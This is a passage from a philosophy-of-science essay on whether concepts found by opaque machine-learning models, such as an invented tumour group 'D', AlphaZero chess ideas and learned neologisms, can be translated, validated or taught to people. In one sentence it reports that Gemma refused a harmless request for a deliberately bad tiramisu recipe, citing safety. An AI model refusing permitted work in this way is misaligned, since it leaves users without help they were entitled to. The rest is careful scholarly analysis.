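A concept with no stated links to others is also isolated from what scientists learn elsewhere. Suppose pathologists translate D as "tumours with few immune cells". Immunology then implies that a drug that works by activating immune cells inside a tumour should do little for D patients. If the drug helps them anyway, either the translation or the immunology needs correcting. If someone later shows that the usual stain misses one type of immune cell, pathologists will know to re-examine D. Without a translation, neither result would have any bearing on D.

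Krenn and colleagues apply a similar standard to a case from quantum optics. An algorithm answered an open question about how to produce certain states useful in quantum computing, and the answer contained a new interference effect. Even if the algorithm had gone on to use the effect elsewhere, they would not have been sure that it understood the effect, because nobody would yet have explained the effect within quantum theory.

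Trained models rarely come with such links. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building a machine learning model mostly does not depend on the theory of the field that will use it. AlphaFold2, whose designers built in a good deal of biology, seems to be at least a partial exception. For other models, scientists have to supply the links after training.

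In cancer genomics, the study of the genetic changes in tumours, this is very hard. To explain a cancer, biologists look for a mechanism, meaning the molecules and processes involved and how they are organised to produce the disease. Ratti explains that to get a mechanism out of a network, they would have to match the network's components, and then the relations between them, with biological ones. Ratti and a co-author concluded in 2021 that this could not be done. Models tend to predict better the more features they have, but a mechanism becomes harder to grasp with every part that biologists add. That seems to show that the task is difficult, not that it is impossible, since biologists might need to interpret only the part of the network that separates group D from the rest.

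D can also have links to other concepts before it is completely translated. If trials show that D tumours respond to a certain drug, that finding connects D to pharmacology, although nobody can yet define D. This link is weaker than one that follows from a theory, because when a D patient fails to respond, doctors won't know whether the network misclassified the tumour, the drug works differently from what they thought, or D is really two diseases. But it is still a link, and later findings can overturn it.

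### Translating without a theory

Scientists need theory to translate a model's output into scientific concepts, and sometimes they don't have it yet. Kieval (2022), in *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, calls the resulting problem "semantic opacity". It arises with unsupervised models, which look for patterns in unlabeled data, when people can translate the output only by making theoretical assumptions about the subject the model was supposed to shed light on.

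A network might sort brain cells by their electrical activity, in a region neuroscientists know little about, and find six groups. To say that the cells in one group "detect errors", a neuroscientist would have to assume that the region deals with errors, which is the sort of thing the study was meant to find out. Kieval thinks this problem is especially likely in exploratory research, where theory gives experimenters little guidance, and that the usual techniques for making models interpretable are poorly suited to solving it. In this example, such a technique might show which electrical signals put a cell in the group, but not what those signals do for the brain.

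Requiring translation before accepting a new category has a serious problem. The requirement would exclude categories for longest in fields with little theory, where they could be most valuable. Where scientists already have a rich theory, they can translate a new category fairly easily, but it may not add much. A defender might reply that scientists have always interpreted new observations with theories that could be wrong, and corrected both as they went along. That is true, but a neuroscientist who spends ten years correcting a provisional translation has been using the category all that time without an established translation.

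### What the "airplane" unit detects

Scientists may choose the wrong word even when they have plenty to choose from. Räz examines how researchers attach human concepts to parts of image networks, starting with a method called network dissection.

In one study, researchers labelled the units of a network that had learned to recognise types of scene, such as airfields and hangars. For each unit, they located the regions of the pictures that activated it most strongly and compared these with regions that a separate program had marked and labelled from a fixed list of concepts. They gave the unit the label that matched best. One unit was labelled "airplane", although nobody had trained the network to recognise airplanes.

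Network dissection can only return a concept from its list. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best explanation we have thought of may be the best of a bad lot. If the unit responded to something people have no word for, the method would give it the nearest available label, and the result would look like a successful translation.

Researchers can drop the list and look directly at the regions, but the part of a picture that contains an airplane also contains many other things. Räz suggests that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" rather than a plane. Quine raised the same difficulty about human languages, where pointing at things does not settle which of their features a word refers to. Researchers could test whether the unit responds to a striped metal pipe, which would eliminate one rival description, but others would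 still fit everything they had tried.

Two other methods have versions of this problem. In *feature visualisation*, researchers generate an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Some of these images have a fairly clear meaning, some seem to mix several things, and some look like nothing recognisable. The images also depend on technical choices researchers make to get natural-looking pictures. In *testing with concept activation vectors*, researchers choose a concept, collect examples of it along with random counterexamples, and find the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two sets. They then measure how closely that direction aligns with the one for a class the network predicts. Researchers can test any concept they have already thought of, but the examples don't fully determine which concept they are testing.

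Räz thinks researchers can reduce the problem by combining methods that have different weaknesses. If feature visualisation and concept activation vectors both produce the label "airplane", the label is more credible than if only one does. Researchers could also create artificial data with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as for whole animals, and check whether the methods recover the intermediate concepts. Both remedies work best for concepts people already have, so they help less with a category like D.

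Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts the assumption behind such labels, arguing that the evidence does not justify a general belief that units, groups of units or layers represent individual aspects of what a model is about. Duede holds that scientists may at most treat the model as something like a highly idealised one, whose parts need not correspond to parts of the world.

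So a translation is itself a hypothesis, and a wrong one can do harm. Pathologists who wrongly believed that D meant "few immune cells" might stop investigating it, whereas with only the letter they would at least remember that they didn't know what it meant.

### Explanations of a model and claims about the world

A correct translation reduces the model's opacity, but link uncertainty remains, because the phenomenon may not work the way the model does. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of what a model does that researchers produce after training it, such as a map of the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Much of the research on these methods concerns whether they are *faithful*, meaning that they describe the model correctly. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly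 faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not show how the phenomenon is organised.

Training makes a model approximate the real relationship between inputs and outcomes in nature, and an explanation method then produces an explanation from the model. Scientists check the model's reliability by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. They don't examine how nature gets from the inputs to the outcomes in either comparison, so passing both checks doesn't show that the explanation describes this process correctly.

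Their main example is a set of networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. Maps of what the networks relied on highlighted the edges of the images and the laterality markers, the small letters that show left or right. When researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked their images differently.

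The explanations were faithful throughout. They showed the model's reliance on markers in the same way as its reliance on cloudy areas of the lungs, and didn't indicate that only the cloudy areas were medically relevant. Researchers could tell the difference because they knew what radiologists look at and where the images came from.

Oh and Jin then consider a shortcut that tests at new hospitals would miss. Sick patients may lie or stand differently from healthy ones when they are X-rayed, and this may be true at every hospital researchers can reach. A network that relies on posture would make the same predictions as one that detects disease, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. A single X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture could distinguish them, but researchers would have to look for such a case or create it by altering an image.

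Even a model that uses no shortcuts could work differently from nature. Two calculators may give the same product for every pair of numbers, although one adds repeatedly and the other looks up the answer in a table. Someone could describe accurately how each one works and still be unable to tell, from the answers alone, which of them works like a third calculator that nobody has opened.

Oh and Jin therefore distinguish claims about how a phenomenon *possibly* works from claims about how it *actually* works. A faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how the phenomenon might work, as a hypothesis worth testing, but only if something outside the model makes that hypothesis plausible. The explanation cannot establish how the phenomenon actually works without outside evidence.

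### What a translation is good for

The X-ray case also provides the best surviving argument for translation. "Laterality marker" is an ordinary term in radiology. Because researchers had a name for what the networks were using, they could see that it had nothing to do with the lungs, and they knew what to swap to confirm it. If the networks had relied on an unnamed pattern of grey across the whole image, the maps might have been just as faithful, but nobody would have known whether to worry until the networks failed somewhere else. In the posture case, the networks might never fail anywhere researchers looked. Someone would have to suspect posture before thinking to look for the one patient who would settle the matter.

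Translation can thus expose a mistake that further testing on similar data would not reveal. This is a strong reason to attempt it, and to be more cautious about a category when the attempt fails. It does not justify a ban on untranslated concepts, because a mistaken translation can also hide an error, and people who have learned a new concept may be able to criticise it without restating it in old terms.

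How much translation scientists need also depends on what they want to claim. A biologist who claims that D tumours are deadly because they escape the immune system has to connect D with immune cells. Believing that D is a real type of tumour requires less. Doctors have often recognised a disease before they knew its cause, and a biologist could reasonably believe in D before knowing its cause, given some support besides the network's own record. Oh and Jin mention that such support might come from an independent theory of the phenomenon, evidence from systems whose structure scientists already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

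## The case for judging a finding by outside evidence

Other philosophers would judge a category such as group D by evidence from outside the model. Emily Sullivan's argument about what people can learn from a model they cannot follow supports this view, as does Eamon Duede's argument about when a discovery depends on such a model.

### Sullivan on link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan introduces link uncertainty with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which doesn't involve machine learning. Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could segregate a city. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where 70% of its neighbours were of the other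 kind.

Anyone can follow these rules, but link uncertainty was high because nobody had checked whether real people move house for such reasons. Researchers tested this only many years later and found limited support.

People can also learn from models that are partly opaque. A climate scientist whose program calculates factorials doesn't need to know whether the computer finds 7! by working up from 1 or down from 7. Sullivan makes an exception for a model if people know only its inputs and outputs. A box that turned mixed boards into segregated ones by unknown rules would explain nothing. She thinks neural networks are not that opaque, because researchers know how they trained them and can find out roughly which features matter.

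She then compares three medical and social-science networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical problems. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. That suggests the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and link uncertainty is higher.
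- A third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling which of two people was gay. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the face. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other evidence counts against the theory. Link uncertainty is very high.

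Since all three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains why people can learn so much more from the first than from the last.

The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but is less convincing as evidence that opacity does not. Dermatologists know how moles look in general, but this network might use some other part of the photograph. Doctors also had good reason to connect chest X-rays with COVID-19, but the networks that Oh and Jin discuss still relied on the letters at the edge of the image. Critics of the other two networks recognised a weak link because they had some idea of what the networks were using, such as screening tests or grooming. In later work, Sullivan says that the high-level features a model relies on matter, though its inner details do not. Sullivan adds in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*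 that when mistakes would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside validation and more transparency.

The analogy with Schelling's checkerboard is also questionable, because Schelling started from an assumption about people, whereas engineers fit a network to real-world data. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) instead proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without specifying what produces them.

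### Duede on discovery and justification

Philosophers distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which they show that it is right. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream has to defend only the idea. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. Opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding, but it is harmless when the output only directs their attention to something and they then justify the resulting claim in the ordinary way.

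Duede considers a good score on held-out data too weak to establish a finding, but it can still be strong enough to help scientists decide what to investigate. By his standard, such a score is not enough for AlphaFold2, because the protein structure it predicts is itself the finding.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's first example comes from mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians treat two knots as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. They tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same under any such deformation. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, which is a whole number. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around a "hyperbolic" knot, measured in that space's natural geometry. Mathematicians had imagined that the algebraic and geometric invariants might be connected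 but did not know how.

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the test knots, against about 25% by chance, and according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) it was never wrong by more than 2. This suggested that the signature and the geometric invariants were related.

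The team then measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. It responded most to three inputs: a number λ, called the longitudinal translation, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, the meridional translation. Roughly, λ describes a trip along the knot and μ a trip around its strand, both measured in the geometry close to the knot. According to DeepMind (2021), this step guided the mathematician Marc Lackenby to a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which is the real part of λ/μ.

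The team conjectured a relation between the natural slope and the signature, constructed unusual knots that violated it, and corrected it until they had something they could prove. The theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius, which measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. So the signature is about half the natural slope, within a margin that depends on the volume and injectivity radius.

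The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem would still be true if the team had later discovered that half the training data were wrong. The network's score could not have replaced the proof, because even a strong statistical relationship is not a theorem, as Grünbaum (2022) points out about this kind of work in *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning*.

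Duede argues that the team didn't have to interpret the network to pick out the three inputs, because the inputs were readable from the start and the team could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. That seems right, but it limits what the example can show. Nobody interpreted anything inside the network, so nobody knows whether it contained a counterpart of the natural slope. The natural slope was a new concept, but a human one that Lackenby could define in a line from quantities mathematicians already had. Mathematics is also the field where justification is most cleanly separate from discovery, because a proof settles whether a claim is true.

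### Where aftershocks fall

Duede's second example comes from seismology, where nobody can prove a claim, so the justification has to come from observations. A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and seismologists have long used a measure called the Coulomb failure stress change to explain where aftershocks occur, but it doesn't work very well. In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried a neural network instead, in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*.

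They divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into cubes 5 km on a side and trained the network to predict which cubes would contain aftershocks within a year. For each cube, the network took as input the absolute values of the six components of the stress change, and their negatives. It had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 parameters. They trained it on about three quarters of the earthquakes and tested it on the rest.

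They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.849, and the Coulomb measure's was 0.583. Even so, only 6% of the cubes where the network predicted aftershocks had any, compared with 3% for the Coulomb measure.

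To find out what the network had learned, the team compared its forecast for an idealised fault with 40 candidate measures. Three of them each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecast: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (which engineers use to predict when a material will give way), and the sum of the absolute values of the stress components. The first two, used alone on the test earthquakes, scored about 0.847. Unlike in Schwartz's example from particle physics, quantities that people can understand performed nearly as well as the network.

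Duede says geophysicists had not considered the three quantities relevant. However, DeVries and colleagues say earlier studies had successfully used several of their measures, including changes in shear stress. As far as they knew, only the sum of absolute values was new as an explanation of where aftershocks occur.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, went further. They pointed out that members of the same team had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 with these stress measures in 2017, without a deep network. They then replaced the network with a single unit that takes one stress measure x and calculates

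Pr = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)))

This has two adjustable numbers, β₀ and β₁, and it also scored 0.85. Stress is not something anyone measures directly, since seismologists have to estimate it using assumptions about the rock. So Mignan and Broccardo also tried a version that used only the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d (how far the two sides of the fault moved), both in metres:

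Pr = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)))

With a slip of 1 metre, a cube 10 km away gets a score of 0.71 and a cube 100 km away gets 0.19. These scores are far too high to be realistic probabilities, but they rank the cubes slightly better than the network did, with an AUC of 0.86. In other words, aftershocks tend to happen near the fault, especially when the fault has moved a long way.

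It is hard to call the network's result a discovery after this. Neither the accuracy nor most of the stress measures were new, and the network looked impressive next to the Coulomb measure, which was a weak benchmark. The problem may be common in the field, since *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), a review of 77 papers, found that simpler models seem to do as well as networks or better. DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade saw their work differently. In a reply to another critic, quoted by Synced (2019), they said they had aimed to gain some insight into aftershock patterns and had done so.

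DeVries and colleagues suggested that the stress measures may control how earthquakes trigger aftershocks, but this is uncertain too. Stress changes are generally largest near the fault, so maps of stress and of distance look similar, and a formula with no stress in it predicts the aftershocks just as well. The scores therefore aren't evidence that stress is responsible. To establish that, seismologists would need places where stress and distance give different predictions, or other evidence about how rock fails. This link uncertainty arises even in a model with three adjustable numbers that anyone can read.

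Duede's argument still holds without this example. Anyone can test the maximum shear stress against real earthquakes without using the network, and Mignan and Broccardo showed that the network was unnecessary by testing simple quantities directly. But the example no longer shows that an opaque network led seismologists to something they would otherwise have missed.

### When a lead is worth following

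Even if scientists use a network only to find leads, a bad lead can waste years. In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) ask when scientists should follow a lead from a network. In their account, an investigation can end with scientists accepting the idea, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, minus the expected cost.

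A lead needs much less support than a finding, because it only has to make a study worth doing. Suppose that finding the cause of D tumours would be worth 100 units to the hospital's biologists, ruling out their hypothesis would be worth 10, and an inconclusive result would be worth nothing. The study costs 10 units. Without the network's results, the biologists put the chances of these outcomes at 2%, 48% and 50%, so the expected benefit is 6.8 units and the study isn't worth doing. If the network's results raise the chance of finding the cause to 10% and lower the chance of ruling out the hypothesis to 40%, the expected benefit is 14 units and the study is worth doing, although it will probably not find the cause.

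However, the calculation depends on the 10% being accurate. If the biologists had chosen group E, which may just be the samples that were frozen late, the network's excellent score would have misled them about their chances. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call this an "illusion of pursuitworthiness", and expect it to become more common because networks produce leads so quickly and easily. They therefore think Duede's standard of a good held-out score is incomplete, and that scientists should also ask whether a lead fits what they already know. So even in the context of discovery, opacity can do harm, though by wasting effort rather than by producing a false finding.

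### Evidence without explanation

Sullivan's claim was about understanding, and Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning* that outside evidence is not enough for one important kind, understanding *why* something happened. For that, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it for good reasons, and be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

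Beisbart considers a group of networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their designers had used hardly any meteorology. One can write such a prediction as an argument: today's temperature and pressure have certain values, tomorrow's values depend on today's in the way the network calculates, and therefore tomorrow's values will be such and such. The second premise may well be true, but as it stands it states no law, cause or mechanism. A conventional weather simulation makes predictions in a similar way, but its programmers built in the laws of fluid motion, so they know it contains at least part of an explanation. Nobody knows whether the networks also contain part of an explanation or only track correlations.

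Reducing link uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. Meteorologists could have overwhelming evidence that the network's outputs match the real weather and still not know whether anything inside it amounts to an explanation. A doctor might have excellent evidence that Deep Patient's predictions are right and still be unable to say why a particular patient developed schizophrenia.

In one apparent counterexample, researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets and moons and extracted Newton's law of gravity from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built the network so that certain parts represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

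Beisbart agrees that scientists can use a model to collect pieces of an explanation. In one study, a machine learning model reproduced the observed warming only when climate researchers included the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions. This suggests that emissions are a partial cause, provided that the model tracks the real relationship and that no other cause changes along with emissions. The researchers needed to know a good deal about the climate, but not how the model worked inside.

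This is a serious objection to Sullivan's account of understanding, but a weaker objection to using outside evidence to decide what is real. Seismologists, for example, could be sure that aftershocks cluster near faults before they knew why.

### Findings that only the network can apply

In both of Duede's examples, people could state the final claim without mentioning the network. Mathematicians can calculate the natural slope of any hyperbolic knot, and seismologists can calculate the shear stress in any cube of rock. Group D is a harder case. Suppose a clinical trial finds that a drug doubles the survival time of D patients and doesn't help anyone else. This result counts as outside evidence because it comes from patients, not from the network's past record. But the claim "D tumours respond to this drug" still contains a term that only the network can apply.

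Doctors in another city who want to use the result have to run the same network. If the hospital retrains it and some tumours move from D to B, the trial's result may no longer hold for the new group D. If a new laboratory machine slightly shifts the measurements, the network may start putting different tumours in D without anyone noticing. The trial justified the claim, but anyone who applies the claim still relies on the network as an instrument, so Duede's own doubts about trusting networks as instruments apply to it.

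AlphaFold2 is an intermediate case, because chemists understand its outputs and can check them by experiment. But the public database contains more than 214 million predicted structures, far too many to check one by one. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues say that biologists treat the predictions as useful hypotheses and judge them partly by what they know about how proteins fold. Biologists can do this because they understand each prediction, whereas a pathologist who sees only the letter D has much less to judge.

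Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, would avoid the problem by asking machines for theories instead of predictions. The machine could remain a black box, just as physicists don't have to submit brain measurements with a new theory. But its output would have to be a mathematical statement connecting quantities that people can measure. New concepts would be allowed if they referred to existing ones or modified them. Their example is an invented word, "barbarbar", which starts to mean something to a reader who learns that a barbarbar is a mammal. This asks for less than a translation, since the reader still doesn't know which mammal it is. "D is a type of tumour" would satisfy that part of the requirement, but it wouldn't give doctors a way to identify D tumours without the network, so the trial's result would still depend on the network.

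Other philosophers doubt that science can absorb such a concept when there is little existing theory to connect it to. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* discusses two of them. Ratti argues that biologists rely on existing theory to judge whether an unexpected output is reliable, so in practice machine learning extends their theories without changing the basic concepts. Florian Boge thinks that in the most exploratory research, where little theory is available, a network will probably not lead to new concepts unless unusually gifted people happen to be there to make the connection. If they are right, outside evidence will be hardest to interpret for the most unfamiliar concepts.

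Champion replies that scientists can start from familiar categories and still end up with new concepts. The aftershock team used the ordinary label "aftershock", but what mattered to theory was how to describe the way aftershocks relate to the main earthquake. The general point is reasonable, but Mignan and Broccardo's reply weakens the example, since most of the quantities that described this relationship were already familiar.

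A drug trial repeated at other hospitals could still give biologists good reason to believe that D is a real type of tumour before anyone has translated the concept. The remaining weakness is that they rely on a single trained model to tell which tumours are D. Pathologists could remove that weakness by learning to recognise D tumours themselves, even if they couldn't explain how.

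## The case for learning new concepts instead of translating them

Some researchers want scientists to learn machine concepts from examples, much as a child learns to recognise dogs without needing a definition. Like the defenders of translation, they want people to understand what they use. But they expect people to learn new concepts, as physicists did with space-time, instead of describing everything with the concepts they already have.

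### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, pictures what machines know (M) and what people know (H) as two overlapping circles, with shared concepts in the overlap. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess purely by playing against itself. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its internal states.

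The part of H outside M contains concepts that only people have, such as a patient's consent. The invented hospital's network lacks this concept because it receives only gene activity and survival times. The part of M outside H contains concepts that only machines have. The usual example is move 37 in the second game of Go between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished commentators, and AlphaGo may have been following a general pattern that no human player had noticed. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet identified such a pattern.

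*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human concepts in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. In the early layers, concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations, but the figures show only that human concepts are harder to detect in the deeper layers and don't show what has replaced them.

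Teaching people a concept moves it from the machine-only region into the overlap, so H grows. But the picture doesn't show whether people could define a machine-only concept in existing terms. Group D lies outside H whether pathologists could soon define it in one sentence of those terms or could never define it at all.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts. People who share a word can refer to a complicated idea briefly and combine it with other words. A new word is also a warning not to assume too much. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept its own name, because it probably differs from human ideas of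 sentiment in ways nobody has discovered. A new name would also help with the problem Räz found in the "airplane" unit, where a familiar label may hide that the network detects something else.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but argue that the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". The concession weakens the claim in the paper's title, because new words can be a great convenience even if understanding is possible without them.

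They also describe a way to add a word to a language model. Such a model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The method has three steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, for example that of an unrelated word.
2. Write prompts that contain the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each with a preferred response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't.
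3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, so that the model favours the preferred responses.

The third step is to search for the embedding E_w that minimises the average loss L(x, y_c, y_r), where x is a prompt, y_c the preferred response and y_r the rejected one. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

Two of their three experiments gave human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. One new word made it follow length instructions that it otherwise never satisfied. Another made its answers more varied. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance in ten guesses. With this second word in the prompt, Gemma's chances improved greatly.

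Only the third experiment conveyed a concept from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word to stand for whatever separated the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. Answers averaged 3.8 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, citing safety. A reader can learn from this that Gemma gives its own refusals low marks, but that discovery is small and easy to state in English.

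In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but even a model's own description can lose most of a word's effect. For a word that made Gemma use "like" constantly, the description closed 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

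An ordinary English word can work as a translation for a machine and still mislead an English speaker. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, fell from 37 to 4. They call "lack" a "machine-only synonym".

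They also trained a word for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable. This comes closer to a true machine concept, because a researcher can collect examples by computer without knowing what they have in common. However, someone can use the word to get such answers and still not know what they share. Later work, such as *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), also treats new words mainly as a way to control models. In these experiments the model learns the word, and people gain a name they can use to control it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and think people can learn only concepts that lie just beyond what they already know.

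### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best test of whether people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues first described it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, so for any position there is a sequence of moves it prefers and others it considers worse. Let z_t⁺ be the state of one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z_t⁻ its state after t moves of a worse one. The team looked for a direction v that satisfies

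v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t

In other words, the concept had to be at least as present at every step of the preferred plan as at the same step of the worse one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They did not have to specify the concept in advance. Among the directions that qualified, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero.

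The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, chose different moves. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by teachability. For each candidate, they collected "prototypes", positions where the preferred plan fitted the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student improved faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

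The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They kept a concept only if, for any number of directions used, they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 candidates in 100 survived both filters. "Novel" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, though some player may still have thought of it.

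Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and had to find the best continuation. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first and last stages, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

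| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points matches 7 of 16.) Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

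Remarkably, players this strong improved after studying only a dozen or so examples. But the study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too low. Calculated across the 13 concepts, it would be at least 0.3, given the numbers of gains and losses. The average gain would probably still be real, but its size would be much less certain.

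It is also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. That trade normally loses, but here White is better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Another puzzle for the same concept involves quite different moves, and Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the two isn't obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

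Perhaps that player acquired a concept that neither the player nor the researchers can define, which would be a clear case of teaching without translation. Or perhaps the player learned a more general lesson, such as taking strange-looking moves seriously when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, because they already look for unusual ideas. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have helped to settle the matter, but the study made such a comparison only for the machine student.

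In chess, the rules never change and AlphaZero is stronger than any human, so its choice of move is a reasonable standard for a correct answer. The hospital could not assume the same of its network, and pathologists who learned to sort tumours exactly as the network does might only have learned its mistakes.

### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

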